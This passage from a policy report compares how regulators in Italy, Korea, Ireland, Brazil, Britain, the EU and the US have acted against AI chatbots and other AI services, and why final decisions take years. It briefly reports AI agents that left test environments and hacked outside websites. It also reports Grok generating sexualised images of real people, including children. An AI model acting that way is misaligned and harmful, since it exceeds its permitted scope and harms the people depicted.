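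Two days were enough for the Garante because the evidence was simple and did not depend on how the model worked. DeepSeek's privacy policy was only in English, did not match each use of data with a legal basis, and stated that the company kept data in China. The firms had named no representative in the EU, which the GDPR requires of foreign companies that serve people there. The order does show signs of haste, since it dates the privacy policy to 5 December 2025, ten months after the order itself.

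DeepSeek partly complied before the Garante issued its order. Defying the Garante is a crime in Italy, but the threat of prosecution has little effect on a company with no staff or property there. The Cross-Border Data Forum article described the ban as still in force in March 2026 and DeepSeek as effectively shut out of the Italian market.

Korea's PIPC took 16 days longer and got a voluntary suspension. It had been watching the service since launch and had found that its communication functions and data policies did not fit Korean law, according to ThaiCERT's *South Korea Temporarily Suspends DeepSeek App Downloads Over Data Protection Concerns* (2025). The commission suggested that DeepSeek pause the app and fix it. DeepSeek agreed, and the app disappeared from the Korean versions of Apple's and Google's stores at 6 p.m. on Saturday 15 February, according to Associated Press' *South Korea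 pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025). The commission believed this was the first time DeepSeek had voluntarily suspended its service anywhere, The Korea Times (2025) reported.

The pause applied only to new downloads. People who already had the app could keep using it, the website stayed up, and anyone with a foreign app-store account could still install it, according to The Korea Daily's *Korea suspends DeepSeek app downloads over user data transfer to ByteDance*. The commission told the newspaper that a full ban might be controversial before it had established that DeepSeek was at fault. In the meantime, it advised existing users not to enter personal information (The Asia Business Daily, 2025).

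On 24 April, 68 days after the pause began, the commission announced that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without their consent. The data included text users had typed, which went to a firm linked to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The commission told DeepSeek to delete that text and imposed no fine. Downloads resumed on 28 April. The commission kept its promise to be quicker than in its earlier joint inquiry into OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which had taken five months.

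Italy issued a much harsher order than Korea, and sooner, but there is no sign that DeepSeek changed anything for Italian users except the app's availability. Korea got DeepSeek to change the product, but existing users remained exposed for ten weeks in the meantime, with only a warning to protect them.

### Halting the training while the chatbot runs

Two regulators have gone after the data that goes into a model. In both cases the chatbot itself stayed online.

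X, Elon Musk's social network, allowed its users' public posts to be used by default to train Grok, the chatbot made by his AI company xAI. Users who objected had to find a setting and turn it off, according to Silicon Republic's *DPC says X has paused processing EU user data after court order* (2024). X had mentioned AI training in its privacy notice in September 2023, according to Syrenis' *Irish Regulator Wins Battle Against X's AI Model* (2024), but most users learned of the setting in late July 2024, after training had begun.

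X's European base is in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission is its lead authority. In the first full week of August, after lengthy talks with the company, the commission gave up on negotiating and asked the Irish High Court to intervene under section 134 of the Data Protection Act 2018. That section allows the court to suspend, restrict or prohibit data processing when there is an urgent need to protect people's rights. No lead authority in Europe had made such an application before. At the hearing on 8 August, X agreed to suspend its use of the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024).

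The judge, Ms Justice Reynolds, said the matter was urgent because X appeared to accept that it needed extra protective measures, yet had introduced them months after the processing began, and not for all users at once. On 4 September X made its promise permanent and the court struck out the case (Data Protection Commission (2024)). The promise covers the posts of users in the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein from those 86 days (The Irish Times, *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024)).

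How much this achieved is debatable. In the same week it went to court, the commission stopped X from using the posts any further. But the judge's remarks suggest that X was already training the first version of Grok on them, and neither of the commission's two statements mentions withdrawing or retraining a model. The case also did not settle whether the training had been lawful, and the commission asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on that question the day the case ended.

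Brazil moved much faster. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, changed its Brazilian privacy policy from 26 June 2024 so that it could train AI on users' public content. Six days later, the data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered it to stop or be fined 50,000 reais a day, about $9,000 at the time (Digital Policy Alert, *Issued preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy*).

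Brazilian law lets the ANPD issue an urgent order, called a preventive measure, when waiting could cause irreparable harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* describes the ANPD's reasons for issuing one against Meta. People had posted to keep in touch with friends and family, in some cases years earlier, and could not have expected their posts to be used to train AI. Posts can reveal a person's religion, politics or sexuality, which Brazilian law protects more strictly. Meta had notified its European users by email and in the app, but Brazilians would have learned of the change only by visiting its privacy pages, and then needed eight steps to reach the opt-out form. Meta also did not explain how the training served children's interests, which the law puts first.

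Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider. On 10 July the authority refused, because Meta had described protective measures without giving dates for them. Meta had five working days to certify that it had stopped using the data, and the ANPD gave it five more after Meta said that confirming a full halt in that time was technically unfeasible. Even a company willing to comply may therefore need more than a week to be sure that a system of this size has stopped using the data.

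The same month, Meta went further than the order required and switched off its generative AI tools in Brazil, including one that made stickers for WhatsApp (NDTV). On 30 August, 59 days after the order, the ANPD approved a compliance plan and let Meta resume training on adults' data. Meta promised to notify users by email and in the app at least 30 days beforehand, shorten the route to the opt-out form, open the form to people without accounts, and replace identifying details with codes before training. The ban on using under-18s' data stayed in place. As in Ireland, the authority did not settle whether Meta had already used any of the posts, or what should happen to them if it had.

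Ireland took 93 days and Brazil six for several reasons. The ANPD's board could issue an order by its own vote, whereas the Irish commission chose to negotiate and then had to persuade a judge. The ANPD also knew when Meta would start, because Meta had announced the date.

### Three million images in eleven days

In late December 2025, users of X discovered that they could have Grok alter photographs of real people to show them undressed or in sexual poses. Some of these people were children. Because Grok answers from its own account on X, it posted the results publicly.

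The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days (Particle.news, *EU Opens Formal DSA Probe Into X's Grok Over Sexualized Deepfakes*), including at least 23,000 of children (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*). The group took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January, classified them with help from AI software, and scaled up the results. The estimate averages about 273,000 sexualised images a day, including some 2,100 of children.

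The 23,000 figure is half a percent of 4.6 million, so the sample must have held only about 100 images of children. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The three million figure has almost no sampling error, but it depends on what counts as sexualised, and the category included people in underwear or swimwear. *The New York Times* more cautiously counted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or 200,000 a day.

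AI Forensics, a European research organisation, examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. It found that 53% of the images of people showed them in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly. Without the total number of images, we can't calculate a daily rate, but the findings show that such images were common a week before regulators stepped in.

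On 9 January X limited image requests to the Grok account to paying subscribers. By 15 January it had told regulators that the account could no longer make intimate images of people, even for subscribers (Politis' *'X' Rated*). X also said that it had removed the sexualised images of children and banned the users who had asked for them. By then ministers and regulators in several countries were pressing the company, so the changes can't be attributed to any one of them.

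**Britain.** Ofcom contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave it until Friday to explain itself. X met the deadline, and on 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation (Ofcom (2026)). This was quick for a regulator, but at the average rate above, Grok would have made another 1.1 million sexualised images worldwide in the four days X had to reply. Ofcom could not simply order a halt, because the Online Safety Act requires it to gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and hear from the company before imposing anything. The act also sets a high bar for asking a court to block a site.

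On 3 February Ofcom (2026) disclosed a further limit on what it could investigate. The act covers services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. It covers the Grok account on X because the images appear on a social network. But when a chatbot makes an image for one user without searching the web, as in Grok's own app and website, the act generally applies only if the image is pornographic, and then only to require age checks. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the making of illegal images there. The privacy regulator, whose law covers any use of personal data, opened an inquiry into both X and xAI the same day. Creating such an image of an adult, or asking for one, became a crime in Britain only on 6 February, though sharing one was already illegal.

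Ofcom's staff then tested X and Grok with their own accounts in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. They found that some pornography behind X's age gate was visible to users who had not proved their age, and X closed the gap as soon as Ofcom raised it. On 14 October Ofcom gave this as a reason to drop the child-protection part of the case for now and concentrate on illegal content (Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026)). By 5 December 2026, 327 days into the investigation, Ofcom had not announced a provisional decision.

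The European Commission had an earlier warning than most, having sent X questions about Grok on 19 September 2025 after the chatbot produced antisemitic posts that summer (IT-Online). It opened its formal case on the images under the Digital Services Act on 26 January 2026. X had changed the product by then, so the case is mainly about conduct before the scandal. The act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of a major new function and send the Commission a report before launching it, and the Commission is examining whether X did so for Grok (European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026)).

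Vergnolle finds that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material a low risk. She treats the Commission's case as still undecided on 3 December, 311 days after it began. A separate EU ban on AI tools that undress people had taken effect the day before (Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026)), and she doubts that adding rules is better than enforcing existing ones. Her point is strong for X, which the earlier law already covered. The new ban does more against small nudification apps, which the duties on large platforms do not cover.

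Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so on 11 January, while Ofcom was still reading X's reply. Malaysia's communications regulator had sent X notices on 3 and 8 January and thought the answers relied too much on users reporting bad images. It restored access on 23 January, after X changed the Grok account. Indonesia restored access on 1 February, on condition that X kept its promises. Britain and the EU had the same changes by 15 January without blocking Grok.

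### What a regulator can take away

A regulator has the most power over a company that needs its permission to operate. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, needed a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run driverless taxis in San Francisco. It had a few hundred cars, far short of national scale.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise met the DMV the next day. The DMV said it saw video only up to the first stop, learned about the dragging from another agency, and received the full footage on 13 October. Cruise disputed this. Lawyers hired by Cruise concluded that staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor connection and had not pointed out the dragging.

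On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It set no end date. Cruise obeyed, and two days later it also stopped driverless trips in other states. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how their software behaves after a crash. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had resumed driverless rides for the public.

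The DMV could suspend Cruise's permit without going to a judge, and it was then up to the company to get the permit back. The suspension still came 22 days after the crash, and the DMV lacked the evidence for half of that time. It had acted faster in August, when the evidence was plain. The day after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed.

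No chatbot company holds a permit of this kind, so other regulators need another way to apply pressure. Ireland's commission used the prospect of a court order. Preparing such a case takes time and a judge may refuse the order, but the threat can push a company to agree. X conceded at the hearing on 8 August after long talks had failed. Its promise is also harder to break because X made it to a court.

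Meta and DeepSeek seem to have complied in Brazil and Korea because they wanted to keep operating there. The ANPD's fine was tiny for Meta, but Brazil has 102 million active Facebook users and is WhatsApp's second-largest market, so Meta had strong reason to settle quickly. DeepSeek faced similar complaints from the Italian and Korean privacy regulators. It accepted a pause in Korea within weeks of telling the Italian regulator that it had never entered Italy's market.

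If a company won't negotiate, the regulator can turn to businesses that have to obey it. Apple and Google can remove an app from a country's store, and telephone and internet companies can block a site, as they did in Indonesia and Malaysia. Both methods are fast and don't require the company's cooperation, but they also cut off people who use the service for harmless things like recipes, not only those who use it to make fake nude images of classmates.

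### What a block leaves open

Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023 led to a clear rise in the use of tools for getting round censorship, according to the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, who tracked Google searches and traffic on Tor, a network that hides where its users are. Another such tool is a virtual private network (VPN), which sends a user's traffic through a computer in another country so that websites treat the user as a visitor from there. The economists' data cannot show how many Italians kept using ChatGPT with these tools, but most probably did not. People who get round a block are likely to be the most determined users, and in a case like Grok's they may include those doing the harm.

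A block can also miss the place where the harm is happening. Days after Malaysia announced its block, *The Guardian* found the Grok account on X still answering users registered in the country and telling them how easy the block was to get round. The regulator had cut off Grok's own site but not X, where the pictures that caused the outcry were. Italy's order against DeepSeek also leaves the company's R1 model available, since anyone can download it. A business in Milan can run R1 on its own machines or use it through an American cloud provider, and the order does not apply because it covers only DeepSeek's handling of Italians' data. For privacy this is reasonable, since a copy running in Milan sends nothing to China. But the order would not help if the regulator were worried about something the model itself could do.

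Blocking a service also does not undo harm that has already happened. Users who had typed their medical worries into DeepSeek in January 2025 had already sent them to servers in China. X removed images of children from its own site, but it could not remove copies that people had saved. The Irish and Brazilian authorities stopped companies from training a model on more posts, but this did not undo any earlier training. For harms of this type, the days before the first order matter most, because the order can limit only what happens afterward.

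## Why do final decisions take years?

Korea's privacy commission published its findings on DeepSeek 86 days after the first public sign of a problem. That case was unusually easy to close because the commission didn't impose a fine, so DeepSeek had little reason to go to court. In Europe, fining a company that disputes the charges has taken years.

In most investigations, the regulator sends the company questions, studies the answers and, where it can, tests the product. If it thinks the company has broken the law, it sends a statement of objections, which lists the charges and the evidence for them. The company can answer in writing and usually at a hearing. Where the company has an EU base, the lead authority must also show its draft decision to the other national authorities concerned. Only then can it adopt the decision, which the company can challenge in court.

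The table shows how many days these stages took in three cases. The Italian cases concern chatbots, and their days are counted from the urgent order. Luxembourg's case against Amazon was about targeted advertising, but it went through every stage, including two courts.

| Stage | ChatGPT, Italy | Replika, Italy | Amazon, Luxembourg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening to charges | 302 | 390 | 447 |
| Charges to final decision | 281 | 408 | 385 |
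| Final decision to first court ruling | 501 | on appeal in May 2025 | 1,342 |
| First to second court ruling | none | none | 359 |

The regulators took between 19 and 27 months to reach a decision. In Luxembourg, the courts then took more than twice as long as the regulator.

### Replika and the company that did not reply

Replika is a "virtual companion" chatbot made by Luka, a San Francisco company. Users can make it a friend, therapist, mentor or romantic partner. The Garante issued an urgent order against Replika on 2 February 2023, eight weeks before it stopped ChatGPT, after reading press reports and doing its own checks. The sign-up form asked only for a name, an email address and a gender. The chatbot could give children sexually explicit replies, and nothing blocked users who plainly said they were minors.

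Luka promptly shut out its Italian users and asked the Garante to lift the order. After a hearing on 31 May, the Garante suspended the order on 22 June 2023, subject to six conditions. These included an age gate and a waiting period, so that a child who was refused could not immediately try again with an earlier birth date.

The investigation into past conduct took much longer, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). The Garante sent its questions on 6 April 2023, and Luka answered on 8 May. The Garante sent its charges 295 days later, on 27 February 2024. Luka neither replied nor asked for a hearing, but the Garante still took another 408 days to impose a €5 million fine. Of the 798 days between the urgent order and the fine, the Garante spent 32 waiting for Luka's answers.

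The charges were not technically difficult either. They covered the service as it stood on 2 February 2023 and relied mainly on a public privacy policy and a sign-up form that did not ask for an age. The Garante moved the harder subject, how Luka had trained its model, into a new investigation, which it announced with the fine in May 2025. It also reported that Replika's age checks were still deficient, more than two years after it had ordered better ones.

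Part of the work came from Luka being abroad. In its May 2023 answers, the company said that staff at its establishment in the Netherlands took decisions about data, which, if true, would have put the Dutch authority in charge. But Luka did not name the Dutch company or provide an extract from a business register, and its own terms of service described it as a Delaware company operating in San Francisco, so the Garante kept the case. Luka has appealed, and jurisdiction may be its best ground, since a court annulled OpenAI's fine because the Garante had lost jurisdiction to an authority abroad. However, OpenAI had formal recognition from the Irish authority, and Luka's unsupported claim should not be enough.

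### Getting the national authorities to agree

When a company has a lead authority, the GDPR requires that authority to send its draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute by vote, normally within a month or two. In practice, this process can take much longer. Ireland circulated its draft decision against WhatsApp in December 2020 and issued the final decision in September 2021, after several authorities objected and the board made Ireland raise the fine.

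Because OpenAI had no lead authority in 2023, Spain and several German states opened their own cases. France received at least five complaints, and Poland acted on a complaint from security researcher Lukasz Olejnik about false biographical details. The European Data Protection Board set up a ChatGPT taskforce in April 2023 to coordinate these cases.

The taskforce could help the authorities share information and agree on what to say in public, but it could not decide a case. The board specified the taskforce's mandate only on 16 January 2024, according to the EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce*. The report came out on 23 May 2024, and the board presented it as "preliminary views", according to the law firm William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*. The national investigations were still going on, thirteen months after the taskforce began. Ireland had by then been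 OpenAI's lead authority for three months, and a footnote in the report said that the authorities should transfer cases about continuing infringements to Ireland.

The Cross-Border Data Forum article recalls that shortly after the Italian fine of December 2024, a representative of another national authority said confidently that its own decision on OpenAI was ready and should appear imminently. It had not appeared when the article came out in March 2026, and Italy's Garante was still the only European authority to have issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period. PPC Land still counted only the Italian decision in June. Ireland, which now has the other authorities' files, had not published a decision by early December.

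It is hard to say how much the taskforce contributed to the delay. The authorities might have contradicted each other without it, and they could have continued their cases while it met, as Italy did. But a national authority has reason to wait if a joint position is coming, and more reason if another authority may soon take over the case.

### How Amazon's fine came undone

In May 2018 the French campaign group La Quadrature du Net complained about how Amazon used personal data to target advertisements. Amazon has its EU base in Luxembourg, so the case went to Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD. The CNPD opened an investigation in April 2019, sent its statement of objections in June 2020 and fined Amazon €746 million in July 2021, a record at the time. It also gave Amazon six months to change its practices, with a penalty of €746,000 for each day it was late.

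Amazon appealed, and in December 2021 a judge suspended the order to change. The first court held its hearing in January 2024, more than two years after the appeal, and upheld the whole decision in March 2025. Amazon appealed again. On 12 March 2026 the higher court annulled the fine, although it agreed that Amazon had broken the law.

PPC Land (2026) sets out the court's three reasons:

- **Fault.** A regulator may fine a company only if the company broke the law intentionally or negligently. The CNPD had accepted that Amazon did not act intentionally, and it had not examined negligence as a condition for fining at all. It had treated Amazon's good faith only as a reason for a smaller fine.
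- **Choice of measure.** The GDPR also provides for warnings, reprimands and orders. The court found no sign that the CNPD had weighed these against a fine, and in its court papers the authority had called fines "the rule".
- **A missing charge.** The CNPD's final decision found a separate breach of people's right to object to the use of their data. The statement of objections had not included that as a charge, so Amazon had never had a chance to answer it.

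The court could not judge Amazon's negligence itself, because Amazon would then have lost the chance to contest that finding before a lower court, so it sent the case back. The CNPD must now decide whether Amazon was negligent by the standards of 2019, and then whether a fine is still appropriate given that Amazon has since complied.

The missing charge was the CNPD's mistake, and a more careful procedure would have avoided it. But the EU's Court of Justice did not make clear that fines require fault until December 2023, more than two years after the CNPD's decision. Its rulings explain what the law has meant all along, so they also apply to older decisions still before the courts. If the Luxembourg courts had finished before December 2023, the fine would probably have stood. OpenAI's move to Ireland had a similar effect on the Italian fine. A longer case gives the law, or the company's legal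 position, more time to change before the outcome is final.

The authority, CNPD (2026), presented the judgment as largely a success because the court endorsed its main findings and Amazon had brought its advertising into line. Both points are true, but Amazon was under no enforceable duty when it made the change, because the appeals kept the decision's effects suspended (CNPD, 2025). Amazon now asks users for consent, nearly eight years after the complaint.

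### Staff, budgets and waiting

There are few systematic figures on how long cases take. For *GDPR in Practice* (2024), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed staff of the data protection authorities in all 27 member states, and most said they had too few people for the work. Regulators have an interest in saying so, but the dates of individual cases also suggest understaffing. The Garante itself accounted for most of the time the OpenAI case took, and the record of the Replika case has two long gaps with hardly any exchange with the company. Because the Replika case was simple, those gaps seem more likely to reflect a backlog than careful analysis.

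The size of a case relative to the authority handling it also matters. In 2025 the CNPD issued seven corrective measures, of which six were fines between €1,277 and €175,000, according to CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Luxemburg* (2026). The Amazon fine was more than 4,000 times the largest of those. Under the one-stop-shop rule, a small authority can be responsible for one of the world's largest companies because the company put its office in that authority's country.

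PPC Land reported in June that European authorities had announced €7.1 billion in GDPR fines since 2018, and that courts had annulled, or companies were contesting, about €2.8 billion of that. This is about 40% of the total value but not 40% of decisions, because two fines make up about 70% of the €2.8 billion: Amazon's and a €1.2 billion fine that Meta is contesting. Most fines are small and are not appealed. The disputes are concentrated among the largest companies, which are also the most able to deploy an AI service nationwide.

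PPC Land also reports that only 1.3% of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine, and that Ireland has collected 0.6% of the fines it announced against big companies. The second figure comes from noyb, a privacy group that often litigates against the Irish authority. Court cases over most of the uncollected money are still pending.

### Deadlines from April 2027

The EU has tried to speed up cross-border GDPR cases. Parliament and the Council adopted Regulation 2025/2518 on 26 November 2025 (Pingen, 2026, *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*). It sets common rules on which complaints an authority must accept and, for the first time, deadlines for the investigation. According to the law firm Matheson, the regulation came into force on 1 January 2026 but covers only cross-border cases that begin after 2 April 2027.

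When the Council and Parliament agreed on the text of the regulation in June 2025, the Council said ordinary investigations would have a limit of 15 months, with up to 12 more for the most complex ones, and that cases under a simpler form of cooperation would have 12 months in total. The limit applies until the lead authority sends its draft decision to its counterparts. The regulation sets no deadline for the courts.

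These limits would have made little difference to the cases above.

**Amazon.** If the extended limit of 27 months had run from the opening of the investigation in April 2019, it would have expired on 5 July 2021. The CNPD's draft must have met that limit, because the other authorities had four weeks to comment on it before the CNPD adopted its final decision ten days after the limit. If the limit had run from the complaint in May 2018, the draft would have been most of a year late. In either case, the limit would not have shortened the court stages.

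Luka, the company behind Replika, had no proven EU base, so the case had no lead authority to which the deadline could apply. Italy's Garante took 26 months, which would have been within the extended limit anyway.

In the ChatGPT case, the Garante had no deadline for the same reason. For its decision to stand, it would have had to finish by 15 February 2024, less than 11 months after its urgent order, so even the ordinary 15-month limit would have been too long. The new rules might have helped once Ireland became the lead authority. If they had applied from that day, Ireland would have had to send the other authorities a draft by May 2025, or by May 2026 with the extension.

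The 27-month maximum is close to the time regulators already took in the slower cases. The deadlines will probably help most with complaints that an authority would otherwise never investigate. In January 2025 the EU's General Court held that Ireland's regulator had to investigate a complaint about Meta filed on 25 May 2018, the first day the GDPR applied.

### Is a slow ruling better than a fast one?

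Regulators and lawyers defend slow procedure on several grounds. Because a fine of hundreds of millions of euros is a punishment, a company should know the charges and be able to answer them before being fined. An urgent order is based on suspicion, which can be wrong. Other companies can also learn what the law requires from a reasoned decision that survives an appeal, but not from a private settlement.

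The Amazon case supports this. The court threw out a charge Amazon had no chance to answer, but two courts upheld the remaining findings, and other regulators can now rely on them as authority on advertising law. A rushed decision might have lost those findings too.

But this defence justifies only the time that regulators spend hearing the company and checking the facts, which was a small part of the total in the Replika case. The 135 days that OpenAI spent on its replies were reasonable for a fair procedure. The Garante could have allowed all of them and still finished 200 days sooner if its own work had taken half as long. More staff would shorten the waiting without taking any rights away from companies.

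The defence also assumes that regulators eventually rule. On 13 July 2023 *The Washington Post* reported that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had sent OpenAI a long demand for documents. The agency was investigating whether the company had used unfair or deceptive privacy and security practices, or misled consumers about risks, including damage to their reputations, according to Akin Gump's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023). More than three years later, the FTC has announced neither a complaint against OpenAI nor the end of the inquiry. FTC investigations are normally confidential, so the agency may have closed this one without announcing it.

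The agency has since opened a new investigation into different questions. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reported that the investigation began in the summer, after companies disclosed that their AI agents had left test environments and hacked outside websites. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the agency had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October. Whether the subpoenas cover anything from 2023 is not public.

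Politics can also disrupt a long investigation or undo its result. In July 2025 the US government used its AI Action Plan to tell the FTC to review its open investigations and final orders for any that "unduly burden AI innovation", according to a law firm's article on Mondaq. Late that year the agency set aside its order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write customer reviews. The commissioners had approved the case in 2024 by three votes to two, and one of the dissenters, Andrew Ferguson, had since become chair, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). Ferguson had criticised the case for resting on what a business could do with the tool. Another commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, pointed out that the FTC had not alleged that any user posted one of the draft reviews, which is a serious argument. Still, companies that had read the order as a guide to the law could rely on it for only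 about a year.

Without a ruling, the first order can remain the only outcome, as with Italy's order against DeepSeek. The lack of a ruling is also bad for the companies, which weakens the fairness argument for delay. For example, no court or regulator has cleared OpenAI over ChatGPT's launch.

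## What can a regulator settle before launch?

Before launching ChatGPT, OpenAI could have consulted a European regulator about most of the issues that the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, objected to in March 2023. The GDPR provides for this through a procedure called prior consultation. South Korea's privacy commission offers a pre-launch review that gives companies more reason to ask, and the EU's AI Act is adding supervised trials. In all three, the regulator waits for the company to come forward.

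### Prior consultation under the GDPR

The procedure starts with an impact assessment, the written analysis of risks that Article 35 of the GDPR requires before a company processes personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. Joint guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities issued in 2017 list nine warning signs. They include large scale, new technology and data about children or other vulnerable people, and processing with two of the nine usually needs an assessment. A chatbot open to a whole country easily qualifies. From there the steps are:

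1. The company describes what it will do with the data, explains why this is necessary and proportionate, sets out the risks to people and lists its measures against them.
2. It judges how much risk will remain with those measures in place. If the remaining risk is high, Article 36 obliges it to consult the authority before it starts.
3. It sends the authority the assessment, the purposes and methods of the processing, the safeguards, and an account of who is responsible for what.
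4. The authority has eight weeks from receiving the request. In a complex case it can take six more, if it tells the company within a month and gives reasons.
5. The authority can stop the clock when it asks for more information, until the company supplies it.
6. If the authority thinks the plan would break the law, it sends written advice. It may also use any of its ordinary powers, including a formal warning or a ban.

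The longest consultation takes 98 days without pauses. OpenAI took 45 days over each of its main replies to the Garante, and a single pause of that length would extend the consultation to 143 days.

Most companies never get past step 2. The regulation's preamble and the authorities' guidelines support reading Article 36 as requiring a consultation only if the risk remains high after safeguards. The article's awkward wording could also be read as requiring one whenever the risk would be high without safeguards, which would cover most large AI services.

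ChatGPT's false statements about people show how much depends on the company's own judgement. OpenAI told the Garante that no model of this kind could be fully accurate, so some risk remained whatever it did. Whether that risk was high is open to argument. A wrong date of birth hardly matters, but an invented criminal conviction could lose someone a job. OpenAI could have concluded in good faith that its warnings to users reduced the risk enough that it had no duty to consult the regulator. It also held that the GDPR did not yet apply to a research preview, so in its view it had no such duty anyway.

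Companies have an incentive to conclude that their remaining risk is low. A company that reports a high risk must postpone its launch by two to five months and give the authority a written account of the product's weaknesses, and the authority may respond with a ban. If the authority does not reply in time, the company still has no approval, because the preamble lets the authority step in later. The maximum fine for failing to consult is €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This is half the top rate, and to impose it the authority must first show that the company misjudged its own risk.

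Unsurprisingly, companies rarely use the procedure. This may partly reflect a benefit of the procedure, since a company that wants to avoid a consultation has to reduce its risks, at least on paper.

An authority that disagrees with the company's judgement usually finds out after launch. In April 2023 Snap released My AI, a chatbot inside Snapchat, to all its British users. Snapchat had 21 million monthly users in Britain, many of them teenagers. That October Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, announced a provisional finding that Snap's pre-launch assessment had not adequately covered the risks, particularly to children. Snap redid the assessment more thoroughly, and the office closed the case in May 2024. Snap was under the same duty as companies in the EU, because Britain kept the GDPR's rules on impact assessments when it left, and it took 13 months from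 the nationwide release to meet that duty properly.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission did better with Google in 2023, without announcing a formal consultation. Google planned to open its chatbot Bard in the EU that June, but held it back after the commission said it had not yet seen an impact assessment. Bard opened about a month late, on 13 July, after Google had agreed to give users more information and control. Google also promised a report three months after the launch. But unlike OpenAI when it launched ChatGPT, Google had an EU base in Dublin and a regulator it would be dealing with for years.

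Article 36(5) of the GDPR lets countries require anyone who processes data for a task in the public interest, such as social protection or public health, to get the authority's permission first. A country could therefore require approval before a ministry launches a benefits assistant for the whole population. The provision does not cover a company that launches a chatbot purely as a business.

The EU may soon change the first step. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025 to simplify digital law, would replace the national lists of processing that needs an impact assessment with a single EU list. It would also add a list of processing that doesn't need an assessment, and a common template for assessments. The proposal would not change Article 36, so companies would still assess their own remaining risk and authorities would still have eight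 weeks to respond.

### Korea's promise not to punish

Companies can apply to South Korea's privacy commission, the PIPC, for a prior adequacy review while they are still planning or building a service. The review is for new products, often involving AI, that existing rulings do not clearly cover. The commission's staff study the plans and work out with the company how it can comply with privacy law, and the commissioners vote on the result. If the company then carries out the agreed plan, the commission does not penalise it afterwards, according to Digital Today. This protection matters more now that fines can reach 10% of revenue.

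The commission presented the idea in August 2023 and aimed to answer applications within 60 days, according to Asia Business Daily's *Eliminating Personal Data Infringement While Preserving the AI Ecosystem*. It began a pilot that October and adopted operating rules on 27 March 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert.

A recent case shows what the commission asks for. Naver, which runs Korea's largest search engine, applied before releasing AI Tab, a chatbot on its search page that gives each user personalised answers. To do this it uses the person's past searches, shopping history and activity on Naver's blogs and discussion groups. The commission's approval became public on 1 June 2026 (MLex's *Naver's 'AI Tab' clears South Korean adequacy review ahead of launch* (2026)). Digital Today lists three conditions:

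- Naver must explain clearly that users can refuse personalised answers, and keep improving those controls in response to feedback.
- It must disclose in its privacy policy and elsewhere which personal information the service uses, and add safeguards against misuse and leaks.
- It must make sure that the service does not infer or use sensitive information from a person's history, and that answers never contain identity numbers, account numbers or card details.

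The first two conditions are easy to check because an inspector can open the settings page and read the policy. The first is a right to refuse, so Naver can apparently personalise answers until a user objects, which people searching for shoes probably don't expect.

Part of the third condition is much harder. A filter can catch a card number because it has a fixed format. But a shopping history that includes prenatal vitamins suggests a pregnancy, and a model that recommends a crib has used that information even if it never mentions the pregnancy. The commission would need to test the service with many invented users to know whether Naver had met this condition.

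Kakao applied in December 2024 for approval of Kanana, an AI assistant that remembers earlier conversations, and the commission announced its approval on 13 March 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kakao AI Chatbot 'Kanana' Data Not Stored or Trained by OpenAI*. The process took 72 to 102 days, depending on when in December Kakao applied. Counted in calendar days, it missed the 60-day target and took roughly as long as a full GDPR consultation.

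The main question in that review was what data OpenAI would receive, because Kanana uses OpenAI's models alongside Kakao's own. Under the plan, OpenAI keeps none of the chat data. Conversations that contain identifying details or account numbers go to Kakao's model, and Kakao encrypts any personal information in what it sends to OpenAI. Users can keep their conversations out of training. Kakao's privacy chief must also report regularly to the board on how the company is managing the risks.

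Settling how two companies' models divide the work is a good use of a pre-launch review, because that division is part of a product's basic design. Kakao could settle it easily on paper in the winter, but would have found it hard to change once millions of people were using the service.

### How well the Korean reviews hold up

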